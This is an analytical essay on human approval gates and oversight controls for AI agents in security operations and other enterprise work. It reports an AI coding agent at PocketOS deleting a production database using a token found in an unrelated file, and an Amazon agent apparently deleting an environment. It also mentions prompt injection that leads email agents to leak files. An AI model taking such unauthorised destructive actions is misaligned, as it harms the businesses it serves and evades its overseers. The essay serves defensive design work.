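If an analyst reviews 200 requests in an eight-hour shift at two minutes each, 80 minutes remain for breaks and all other work. If 1% of the requests are bad, the analyst spends 3 hours 20 minutes on review for each of the two that should be refused. Under dual control, two people would spend 13 hours 20 minutes between them reviewing the same 200 requests.

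The analyst could also approve everything unread and be right 99% of the time. A manager who checked only the analyst's accuracy could barely tell this from careful work. The analyst would get little feedback either, because on most days the unread approvals would have no visible consequence.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of their attention. The result comes from a model applied to scored actions, not from observing people, so the best number of requests depends on the rate of reviewer fatigue assumed in the model.

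The trade-off is simple to state. Let s be the share of bad actions that the rules send to a person, while the rest run automatically. Let c be the share of bad requests the person catches when every action needs approval, and d the share caught when only a few do. Sending fewer requests stops more bad actions if:

s × d > c

If d is 17% and c is 5%, like the early and late rates in Anthropic's experiment, the rules need to send only about 30% of bad actions to the person to break even. But even if they sent every bad action, the person would catch just 17%. Reducing the number of requests can therefore greatly increase the share of bad actions caught, relative to where it started, and still leave most of them undetected.

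### Whether to move beyond case-by-case approval

Some critics want to stop asking people to approve individual actions. Markus Nispel, a technology executive at Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can become a ritual. Nispel would instead have people review outcomes and check that agents stayed within set limits. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the problem of scale, since companies will soon run thousands of agents.

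One of Nispel's own examples shows the limits of reviewing outcomes. An agent repairs a network at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes that are broader than intended. Its constraints don't require it to flag them, so the person who reads the logs in the morning assumes all is well. Reviewing outcomes works only if other controls have already limited the damage and recorded it. A review the next morning is too late to prevent an action such as wiping thousands of devices.

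Defenders of approval reply that people would pay attention if requests were fewer and better supported. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft similarly argues in a response to the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests part of this reply. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. Members of the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action.

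| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, then the participant | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. The comparison is uneven because these participants saw only the actions their rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment.

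Comparing the other two groups gives a cleaner test, because everyone in them saw all seven bad requests. For one group, the model removed nearly half of the requests, all of them legitimate. Participants in that group still approved slightly more of the bad requests than those in the other group, so having fewer requests to review did not improve their judgement.

Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average, so participants had little fatigue to relieve. There could still be a benefit over an eight-hour shift, where Anthropic's experiment suggests that attention declines sharply. Yan's results show that people approve unnecessary actions even when fresh, particularly if an action sounds helpful. In every group, most people approved a call to the airport that nobody had requested.

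All three groups also reported a high sense of control, so a SOC cannot use its analysts' confidence to judge whether its approval process works.

On this evidence, the critics are right that requiring human approval for every action is a weak safeguard. But a SOC can keep human approval and reduce the number of requests by using fixed rules to block forbidden actions and allow harmless ones. Approvers need better evidence and enough time to judge the few requests that remain, and the SOC has to test whether they then refuse the bad ones.

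### Remedies

Seeded test requests are the most direct way to measure whether approvers catch bad actions. The SOC plants a request that a competent approver should refuse, and the gate blocks it from running even if the analyst approves it. One planted request per shift would give each analyst about 20 tests a month. An analyst who caught 16 of the 20 would have a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Several months of results would narrow that range.

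Planted requests would also give analysts the individual feedback that restored the advantage of pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. However, an analyst who suspects a test might refuse or delay a genuine request during an attack, so the SOC should stop planting requests once a serious incident begins. The planted requests should contain realistic mistakes, such as a server mislabelled as a laptop, so that analysts do not learn to look only for absurd commands.

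Some experiments support showing approvers the evidence before the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. An AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A longer justification from the agent may therefore do harm unless it links to records that the approver can check quickly.

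This remedy is awkward to apply to approvals, because the request already tells the approver what the agent recommends. A SOC could show the approver the alert and the inventory entry and ask what to do before revealing that the agent wants to isolate the server. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for actions that require dual control.

The evidence that requiring written reasons helps is weaker. In a study of pilots using airline-style automation, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The students in Skitka's study also made no fewer errors when the word "verify" appeared beside each of the aid's instructions. Approvers given a blank box for reasons would probably write phrases such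 as "looks correct". A more demanding form could have separate fields for the record that supports the action and the service the action might interrupt.

In Skitka's experiment, students taught about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. Such training is cheap and might help approvers refuse bad requests, but it would not help them notice an attack that the agent never reported.

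Separate review, in which neither approver sees the other's answer before deciding, addresses the priming found in hospitals. But partners in the chemical-plant experiment made less effort even when separated, so the SOC should also score each approver individually on seeded tests.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotation, along with regular practice at the underlying task without AI. Rotation may delay habit, but it could also replace an approver who knows the payroll server with one who does not. Long runs of approvals are poor evidence of carelessness when bad requests are rare. If 1% of requests are bad, a run of 100 will contain no bad ones about 37% of the time.

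Approvers also need a way to refuse more than a single command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. An analyst who refuses to isolate a payroll server could then stop the agent from asking to block the server's address instead. Without that option, the agent can keep submitting variations, and a tired approver may eventually approve one.

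## When waiting for approval costs more than acting

An intruder keeps working while a containment request is pending, so even a careful approver can answer too late. Requiring approval makes sense only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the intruder does during the wait.

### How fast intruders spread

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that introduced the measure, reports that the average for criminal attacks fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. According to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, the company's average was 48 minutes a year earlier and 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports that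 ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four in its customers' incidents.

Both companies sell protection against fast attacks, but their averages are close despite their different customers. An average breakout time leaves out intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine.

AI agents can move faster than these averages. Columbus describes an AI agent's attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, which CrowdStrike traced this year. After a firewall or access control blocked the agent's first attempt, it took 29 seconds to try another route to the domain controller. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse. In July, an agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes 42 seconds, though a decoy is easier to break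 into than a well-defended company.

Microsoft found in its annual threat report that attackers once needed days to find passwords, spread through a network and steal data, but with AI they need only minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). The security company Rapid7, however, reports that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks. A SOC therefore has to plan for both fast attacks that use AI and slower ones driven by people.

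### How long approval takes

Most published figures on response times cover much more than the wait for approval. Badlani (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, uses "decision latency" for the whole time between an alert and an authorised action, which includes gathering context, judging severity and escalating the case. Many SOCs may not know their own response times. Crowley found that, for ten years in a row, the metric SOCs most often report has been the number of incidents handled, which does not measure speed.

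Prophet Security's vendor survey, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, found that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. An approver who only checks an agent's evidence should need less time, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on the review itself.

ReliaQuest reports that containment takes four minutes on average with AI agents and 16 hours without automation. A year earlier, the company gave figures of three minutes, which was a best result rather than an average, and 6.3 hours. Manual response is unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the change probably reflects different customers or incidents.

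The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, published a timeline of an attack on its own systems in September. As Columbus reports, detection took 19 minutes, the first response took 19 hours, and containment took another nine hours. The volunteers had to meet in person, so a staffed SOC would be faster. But a company whose approvers are asleep could face a similar delay, however quickly they can read a request.

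If an alert comes 19 minutes after an intruder gets in, and the intruder starts moving to other systems at 29 minutes, the SOC has ten minutes to investigate, get approval and act.

### Comparing the two costs

A formula can show whether waiting for approval is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, and H the harm if the agent acts on a false alarm. Let q be the probability that the approver stops a mistaken action, and D the damage a real attacker does during the wait.

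If the agent acts at once, the expected loss from mistakes is:

(1 − p)H

If it asks first, the approver still lets through a share (1 − q) of the mistakes, and any real attack continues during the wait. The expected loss is:

(1 − p)(1 − q)H + pD

Approval pays when the second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)·q·H > p·D

The left side is the expected harm that the approver prevents, and the right side is the expected damage from waiting. The formula leaves out staff costs and the chance that the approver refuses a correct action. It also leaves out the disruption from isolation during a real attack, because that occurs whether or not the agent asks first.

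The table applies the formula to two invented examples, both with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8.

| Target | H | D | Harm the approver prevents | Damage from waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | $500 | $5,000 | $40 | $4,500 | Act at once |
| Login server | $2 million | $100,000 | $160,000 | $90,000 | Ask first |

The workstation result would hold even with a perfect approver, who would prevent only $50 of harm. Asking first would become cheaper only if p fell below about 7%.

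The login server result is much more fragile, and any of three changes would make it cheaper to act at once:

- The probability of a real attack rises above about 94%.
- The approver catches fewer than 45% of mistaken requests. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so this is a realistic possibility.
- The damage from waiting exceeds about $178,000. If the $100,000 represents a ten-minute wait and damage accumulates steadily, approval stops being worthwhile after about 18 minutes.

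Damage during a real attack probably doesn't build up steadily. It may stay low while the intruder is on one machine, then jump at breakout, when the intruder moves to other machines. Approval just before breakout could therefore be nearly as good as an immediate response, while approval five minutes later could be far worse.

### The cost of a second approver

A second approver raises q from 0.8 to 0.88 if the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier dual-control example. For the login server, this prevents another $16,000 of expected harm. But if the second approver starts only after the first has finished, the wait doubles and costs another $90,000. Even a second approver who caught every remaining mistake would add only $40,000 of benefit.

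Asking both people at once shortens the wait, but the action is still delayed until the slower one answers. Suppose each person's answer time is independent and follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes, and the attack does $10,000 of damage a minute. The slower answer then takes 15 minutes on average, and the attack does an average of $150,000 of damage in that time.

| Arrangement for the login server | Average wait | Harm prevented | Damage from waiting | Net benefit of asking |
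|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10 min | $160,000 | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| Two approvers, one after the other | 20 min | $176,000 | $180,000 | −$4,000 |
| Two at once, if the wait stays at 10 minutes | 10 min | $176,000 | $90,000 | $86,000 |
| Two at once, waiting for the slower answer | 15 min | $176,000 | $135,000 | $41,000 |
| Three at once, with the first answer deciding | 3.3 min | $160,000 | $30,000 | $130,000 |

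In this example, a SOC gains more from one quick answer than from waiting for two. The advantage would shrink if the first person to answer tended to be the least careful. The calculation also leaves out stolen logins and dishonest insiders, and a second approver is much more valuable against both. A SOC might still require dual control for wiping devices, since wiping is rarely so urgent.

### What the formula leaves out

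Wrongful refusals can reverse the login server result. Suppose the approver refuses 5% of correct requests, and an attack that continues after a refusal costs $3 million more than one the SOC contains. The expected cost of these refusals is:

0.9 × 0.05 × $3 million = $135,000

This is nearly twice the $70,000 net benefit of asking one approver. A refusal should therefore lead to further investigation or a smaller action, rather than just closing the case.

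The probability p is also hard to estimate. This uncertainty does not change the result if the estimate is right on average. For example, if p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0, the expected costs are the same as at 0.9. But a consistently inflated estimate makes immediate action look safer than it is.

*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put false positives at 20% to 32% of alerts, which would make p between 0.68 and 0.8. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft detection agent to be correct. The figure was 81.0% for activity after a break-in and 72.9% for the break-in itself, because early signs are sparse and can resemble harmless logins. Confidence is therefore lowest at the start of an attack, when fast containment could prevent the most damage. At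 72.9%, acting at once is still much better for the workstation, but asking first is clearly better for the login server.

The same detector's alerts can also be much less likely to be correct on a network with fewer attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a fraud filter that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops one in 1,000 harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4% of the filter's interventions are correct. If one in 100 were an attack, the same arithmetic gives about 90%. A SOC should therefore estimate p from its own alerts, not from a vendor's average across all customers.

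Attackers can also manipulate p. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) shows that they can deliberately provoke containment and aim it at the accounts whose loss would do the most harm. Because the attack is real, an approver who checks only whether it is real will approve the damaging response. A better approver would choose a smaller action, but the formula omits this benefit because it counts only the false alarms that the approver stops.

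One partial defence is to exempt an emergency administrator's account from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection, but exempting one closely monitored account would leave only a small gap and ensure that someone could reverse the automatic containment of other accounts and devices.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. The attackers in Argentina stole medical records from at least one organisation, and no payment can make those records private again. But isolating a hospital computer by mistake could leave nurses without a patient's medicine list. Clinicians should decide in advance which machines an agent may never isolate on its own, and what staff should do if one of them is attacked.

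Expected values also don't show how badly a single mistake could hurt an organisation. A 10% chance of losing $2 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $200,000. A large bank could reasonably treat the two as equal, but a $2 million loss might bankrupt a small company, so the small company would have a reason to wait for approval even when acting at once is cheaper on average.

### Temporary containment while people decide

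An agent can apply a short, reversible restriction at the same moment it requests approval for a stronger action. For the login server, it might block file sharing with other machines but let people keep logging in. Suppose this stops 70% of the damage during a ten-minute wait and costs $10,000 in disruption whether or not the attack is real. The expected losses are:

| Response | Expected loss |
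|---|---|
| Isolate the server at once | $200,000 |
| Ask one person first | $130,000 |
| Block file sharing and ask one person | $77,000 |

The block is worthwhile here as long as it causes less than $63,000 of disruption. It also reduces the expected damage from waiting five more minutes for a second approver to about $13,500, down from $45,000. That is slightly less than the $16,000 of harm the second approver prevents, although the added disruption from a longer block could outweigh the difference.

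The 70% figure is invented, and a real block might stop almost nothing if the intruder spreads by another route. The intruder may also notice the block and start destroying data sooner. A SOC should test the block against several kinds of attack. It should also limit how often an agent can renew the block, because repeated ten-minute blocks could amount to a permanent one that nobody approved.

### Approving a class of actions in advance

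Pre-authorisation removes the wait, so D is zero, but nobody checks individual cases. It suits actions like isolating the workstation, where an approver would prevent little harm.

In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel suggests that business leaders should decide which processes can tolerate immediate action. They might accept that 1% or 2% of these actions will be mistakes someone has to reverse. However, an acceptable error rate depends on the cost of each error. At a 2% error rate, mistakes cost an average of $10 per isolation for the workstation and $40,000 for the login server.

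Averages can make an unsafe class look safe. Suppose a class of 100 machines contains 99 workstations and one login server that the inventory lists as a workstation, and an agent is equally likely to act on any of them. The average H is about $20,500 and the average D is $5,950, so an approver would prevent about $1,640 of harm per request while the wait would cost about $5,360. Asking first would save $70,000 whenever the target was the login server, but these averages favour pre-authorising the whole class. The SOC needs to look for such exceptions before it pre-authorises a class.

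Badlani recommends sorting actions by reversibility, so that software handles those that are easy to undo and people decide on the rest. Reversibility varies between organisations. A user whose login is revoked may be locked out for a few minutes if software issues a replacement automatically, or for two working days if they have to go through a support desk. The rule is easy to apply, but it is based only on the harm a mistaken action could do. Badlani would have people decide whether to isolate production machines, but during a fast attack on such a machine, waiting for approval could do more harm than isolating it.

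Security teams can pre-authorise an agent gradually. In Badlani's approach, the agent first only makes recommendations, which analysts compare with their own decisions. Once it is accurate enough on one type of alert, it may act alone on that type. To justify letting it carry out containment, analysts should count mistaken actions separately from overall accuracy. Badlani cites CrowdStrike's claim that its alert-sorting agent is more than 98% accurate. If only five of 100 alerts were real attacks, however, an agent with 98% accuracy could have missed two of them.

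### Acting first and reviewing promptly

Review after the action can't prevent a mistake, but it can shorten one. Suppose the agent isolates the login server at once and a person reviews the case immediately, catching 80% of mistakes. If H′ is the harm from a mistake that the reviewer catches and reverses, the expected loss is:

(1 − p)[qH′ + (1 − q)H]

This is cheaper than asking first if H′ is below about $1.1 million, and cheaper than the temporary block with one approver if H′ is below about $460,000. Prompt review therefore works well if most of the $2 million comes from a long outage, but badly if the first minutes do most of the harm, for example by interrupting payments that the company cannot repeat. It has no value for actions that a reviewer cannot undo, such as wiping a device.

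Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption is the best-documented product of this kind. Microsoft describes an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first serious alert, with no analyst involved. Defender took 102 seconds to connect the evidence and choose the action, 14 to start the response, and 12 to carry it out. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity on the machine and no attempt to reach other machines.

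Microsoft counts the 128 seconds from the first alert, at 9:23:20, but its timeline shows that the user opened the malicious file between 8:30 and 9:22, so the intruder may have had much longer. Microsoft also chose the case to promote the feature, and nobody can know what would have happened if Defender had waited for approval. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how much damage automatic isolation usually prevents, though it is good evidence that isolation can be fast.

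The isolation ends automatically after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. After investigating, staff can also release a device or re-enable an account from a central list of actions. That list is useful only if analysts check it, and those Enriquez observed in 2025 mistook Defender's own actions for an attacker's.

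Microsoft claims a precision of at least 99% for Defender's containment actions. It says it first runs new detectors in an audit mode, where they take no action, and releases them gradually. If the 99% held for the login server, waiting for one approver would prevent $16,000 of harm but cost $99,000, so acting at once would be much cheaper. But the figure covers Defender's detectors in general, and a login server's unusual administrative traffic could trigger more false alarms than a typical workstation's traffic. Precision also doesn't account for attacks that Defender misses.

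Other vendors are adding automatic containment. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that in July Blackpoint Cyber launched an agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. A buyer should ask how many mistaken actions an agent has taken on each type of target and how long each one lasted, because both determine how much harm the mistakes do.

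The review also needs a deadline and someone on duty to meet it. A mistaken isolation at midnight could last until morning if nobody looks at it, which may do more harm than waking an approver. If the agent is malfunctioning, reversing one action will not prevent the next mistake. Columbus suggests measuring how quickly a security team can shut down its own agents, and a SOC that lets agents act before approval should practise shutting them down.

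## Applying the same controls to enterprise agents outside security

Companies also use AI agents to pay suppliers, change software, send messages and sort job applications. If software can classify a SOC agent's actions, score their risk and block those that lack approval, it could in principle do the same for these agents. AWS recommends similar tiers for all agents. Its baseline lets agents read data without approval, requires one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders.

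A SOC's action-risk model depends on five conditions that other departments may not meet:

- A short catalogue of actions, so that staff can write a rule for each one in advance.
- An inventory of important assets, so that the gate can distinguish a domain controller from a laptop.
- Tested rollback, so that staff know they can reverse a mistake.
- Staff on call, so that a request gets an answer before it is too late.
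- Complete logs, so that someone can find out what the agent did and why.

Companies may be adopting approval faster than rollback and logs. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a theCUBE Research survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of them let an agent take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI, and 11 admitted they could not fully reconstruct an agent's actions across systems. The sample is too small for reliable percentages.

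### Paying invoices

Payments fit the model well, because finance departments used dual control, in the form of maker-checker, long before AI agents existed. An agent that pays invoices also needs only a few actions, and the list of approved suppliers and their bank details serves as its inventory. A company might use these levels:

| Action | Level | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an invoice with the order and delivery record | Agent acts alone | None |
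| Pay a known supplier up to €1,000 for a matching invoice | Agent acts alone, within a daily limit | None |
| Pay a known supplier €1,000 to €10,000, or less if no order matches | One person | Manager of the budget concerned |
| Pay more than €10,000 | Two people | Budget manager and a finance officer |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Two people | Two finance officers, one of whom phones the supplier on a number already on file |
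| Change its own payment limits | Never | None |

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, gives a similar example, in which an agent approves expenses up to $1,000 and passes larger ones to a person. A company can calculate such a limit from its own records. Let f be the share of invoices that are fraudulent, q the share of those that an approver catches, A the amount of the invoice, and c the cost of one review. If the company cannot recover money paid to a fraudster, a review pays for itself when:

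f × q × A > c

Suppose 0.5% of invoices are fraudulent, an approver catches 80% of them, and a review costs €5. One approver is then worthwhile above €1,250:

5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = €1,250

In the earlier example of dual control with correlated errors, a second approver raised the share caught from 80% to 88%. At the same cost, the second review is worthwhile above €12,500:

5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.08) = €12,500

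The formula assumes that fraud is equally common at every amount, but a fraudster who knows the limit will stay below it. With fifty invoices for €990 each, they could steal €49,500 without any approval. A daily limit of €5,000 would spread these payments over ten days and give staff time to notice. The company might also require two approvers at a lower amount than the formula gives, because dual control protects against dishonest employees as well as mistakes.

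Payments do not meet the requirement for reliable rollback, because a bank may be unable to retrieve money once the recipient has moved it. But most invoices can wait a day, so staff have time to check them and the company rarely needs approvers on call at night.

The supplier list can also be wrong. If a criminal takes over a supplier's email account and sends new bank details, the agent and both approvers may read the same false message. The phone call listed in the table gives one approver a separate source of evidence.

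### Changing software and databases

Engineers can list many of the operations a software agent needs, such as releasing a new version or restarting a service, but coding agents also use shell commands, which can run almost any program.

| Action | Level | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, or edit it in an isolated test copy | Agent acts alone | None |
| Release a change to production, the live system that customers use | One person | Engineer responsible for the service |
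| Change the structure of a production database | Two people | That engineer and a database administrator |
| Delete a production database or its backups | Two people, followed by a 48-hour delay | Owner of the service and a database administrator |
| Run a shell command of its own on a production machine | Never | None |

The catalogue fails for shell commands, its last row. One command can list files, erase a disk or start a script that does both. An agent can also write the same deletion in many ways, so a rule that blocks one deletion command will miss others. Banning shell commands on production machines would be safer, but engineers may need unplanned commands to repair an outage, which is much more urgent than processing an invoice.

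The design from Fleming and colleagues is meant for tasks that nobody has catalogued, but it gives each tool a single risk score, which would be hard to set for a shell. If the score reflects the riskiest command the shell can run, every task that uses the shell goes to a person for approval. If it reflects a typical command, a deletion could run without approval.

The problem is spreading beyond programming. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents that control a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. These agents can do almost anything a person can do on the computer, without specially defined tools. A gate that receives only "click at this position" cannot distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that confirms a payment.

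A company can instead control what the agent can reach. If the agent's machine holds no production passwords and cannot connect to the production database, its shell commands cannot delete that database. The agent can then work freely on a test copy and submit its changes through a short list of gated actions. This depends on the company finding every route to production, including forgotten saved passwords.

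### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent found such a route at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. When a login failed to match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file, then deleted the production database with one command in nine seconds.

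PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so customers arrived at rental counters and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane's staff rebuilt what they could from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

Crane published the account before Railway had found a way to recover the data. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later restored all of it. The deletion had made the ordinary backups appear unavailable, but Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site.

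Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and writes that Railway gave every token full power. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replies that tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Even a limited token for managing web addresses in production might therefore have been able to delete production data.

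Several controls could have applied, with very different chances of success.

| Control | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| A rule in the agent's instructions | None. Crane's project already had rules against destructive actions. |
| Approval in a database tool given to the agent | None. The agent sent its command directly to Railway. |
| Approval for every shell command | Uncertain. The command contained a volume number but nothing to show that the volume held production data. |
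| A token limited to the test environment | It would probably have blocked the deletion, unless both environments shared the volume. |
| Two-person approval inside Railway | It would have held the deletion, and Railway could have shown the approvers what the volume was for. |
| A delayed deletion inside Railway | Crane could have cancelled the deletion and kept the data. |

Railway already had the last control on its website, where users had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and an employee explained this limit in Railway's *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour period to commands sent by software too.

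For a small company, this delay may be more practical than dual control, because the company may not have two people who can judge whether a database should be deleted. The delay works only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, which is likely when the business depends on the database to operate but less likely when the database is an archive.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

AWS, a larger company, had a rule requiring a second person's approval, but the rule did not apply when its coding agent, Kiro, acted. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage the previous December. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder.

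Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set the wrong access permissions. It described a limited interruption to AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions. Nothing in these accounts suggests that customers lost data.

The two explanations are compatible, because wrong permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment but not why it chose to. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need the second approval such changes normally required. The company's ordinary two-person rule should therefore have applied to the deletion, whether a person or an agent requested it.

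Amazon has since required peer review for access to production. If a colleague reviews only the access and not each change, an agent with access could still delete an environment.

### Sending email and sharing files

An agent that handles correspondence also has a short catalogue of actions, but it is hard to judge an action's risk from its name. For example, "send email" could mean sending a lunch invitation or a list of every employee's salary.

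| Action | Level | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a message, or search files the workflow needs | Agent acts alone | None |
| Send a routine message to a colleague | Agent acts alone, after a short hold | None |
| Send a message to someone outside the company | One person | Employee on whose behalf the agent writes |
| Share an internal file with an outsider | One person | Owner of the file |
| Share personal records or unpublished financial results | Two people | Owner of the file and a privacy or legal officer |
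| Make a confidential file public | Never | None |

Rollback cannot undo a disclosure once someone has read the message. The company can withdraw a link, but it cannot remove copies the recipient has saved or make the recipient forget the contents. A mistaken payment is different because a bank or court may be able to return the money.

The inventory is also weak, because a company with a good list of its servers may have no list of which documents contain secrets. A spreadsheet labelled "office plan" might include a hidden column of salaries. The number of recipients is also a poor measure of blast radius, because sending one file to a competitor could do more harm than sending a newsletter to 10,000 customers.

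Holding each outgoing message for 30 minutes would let the sender cancel it during that time. Like Railway's 48 hours, the hold makes an irreversible action temporarily reversible, and the delay would do little harm because most business email is not urgent. The hold would not help if a mistake looked convincing and nobody checked it within the 30 minutes.

Limiting what the agent can read offers stronger protection. Instructions planted in an incoming email could lead an agent to search for confidential files and send them out. An agent that cannot open those files cannot disclose them, even if it follows the instructions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also recommends removing permissions a task doesn't need. For instance, an agent that only summarises email should not be able to send or delete it.

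### Screening job applicants

A screening agent can treat applicants unfairly without taking any single action that looks dangerous. Its catalogue is short, and most entries seem harmless.

| Action | Level | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule interviews or acknowledge applications | Agent acts alone | None |
| Check a professional licence in an official register | Agent acts alone | A recruiter handles any mismatch |
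| Score or rank applicants | One person, plus regular audits of the results | Recruiter who reads the applications |
| Reject an applicant | One person | Recruiter who has read that application |
| Change the selection criteria | Two people | Hiring manager and an employment specialist |
| Infer an applicant's health or religion | Never | None |

Suppose 2,000 people apply for similar jobs, half of them from each of two equally qualified groups. The agent advances 200 people from one group and 150 from the other. Fifty people have lost an interview they would have had under equal treatment, but the agent has also rejected 800 other people from their group. A recruiter who reads 20 randomly chosen rejections from that group would expect to see only about one of the fifty:

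20 × 50 ÷ 850 ≈ 1.2

Even then, the recruiter would see only one debatable decision, not the pattern. A second approver reading the same files would have the same difficulty, so dual control adds little here.

An auditor has to compare results across many applicants to find the pattern. The auditor would need about 900 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 15% at the 5% significance level. A company that fills one job from 60 applications would have to combine results from many jobs. It could also test the agent with pairs of applications that differ only in a name or age.

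Complete logging is the condition least likely to be met. A normal log records each score and decision, but an auditor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers may not collect that information or may keep it separate for good reason. Rollback is also limited, because an applicant wrongly rejected in March may have taken another job by the time an audit finds the problem in September.

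Ranking can also decide the outcome before any approval. If a recruiter has time to read only the top 50 applications, the person ranked 400th never receives a formal rejection that somebody could review. In a similar example from the European Commission, software assigns applicants a risk score from background checks. People formally review the files, but the score heavily influences who advances.

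### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix for security teams in August 2026, but argues that it can record decisions about any enterprise agent, including those that pay invoices or screen résumés. The matrix is a table with one row per workflow, and each row records five decisions: the agent's autonomy, the person accountable for it, the approval gate, the remaining risk, and what would reopen the decision.

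Autonomy has five levels. At L0, a person does all the work, and at L1 the AI only advises. At L2, the AI acts after a person approves each action. At L3, it acts alone within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. At L4, it acts alone and a person audits the results. AiSOC also numbers its tiers from L0 to L4, but its L2 permits some actions without approval, so a company should not copy levels from one scheme to the other.

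An agent can have a different level for each of five classes of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. "Write" covers changes that the agent can reverse in the same system without a saved copy. A row for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented values:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Supplier invoices, starting when an invoice arrives |
| Autonomy by class | Read L4. Write L3: records matching invoices. Send L2: asks suppliers about errors. Spend L3: pays known suppliers up to €1,000 per matching invoice and €5,000 a day. |
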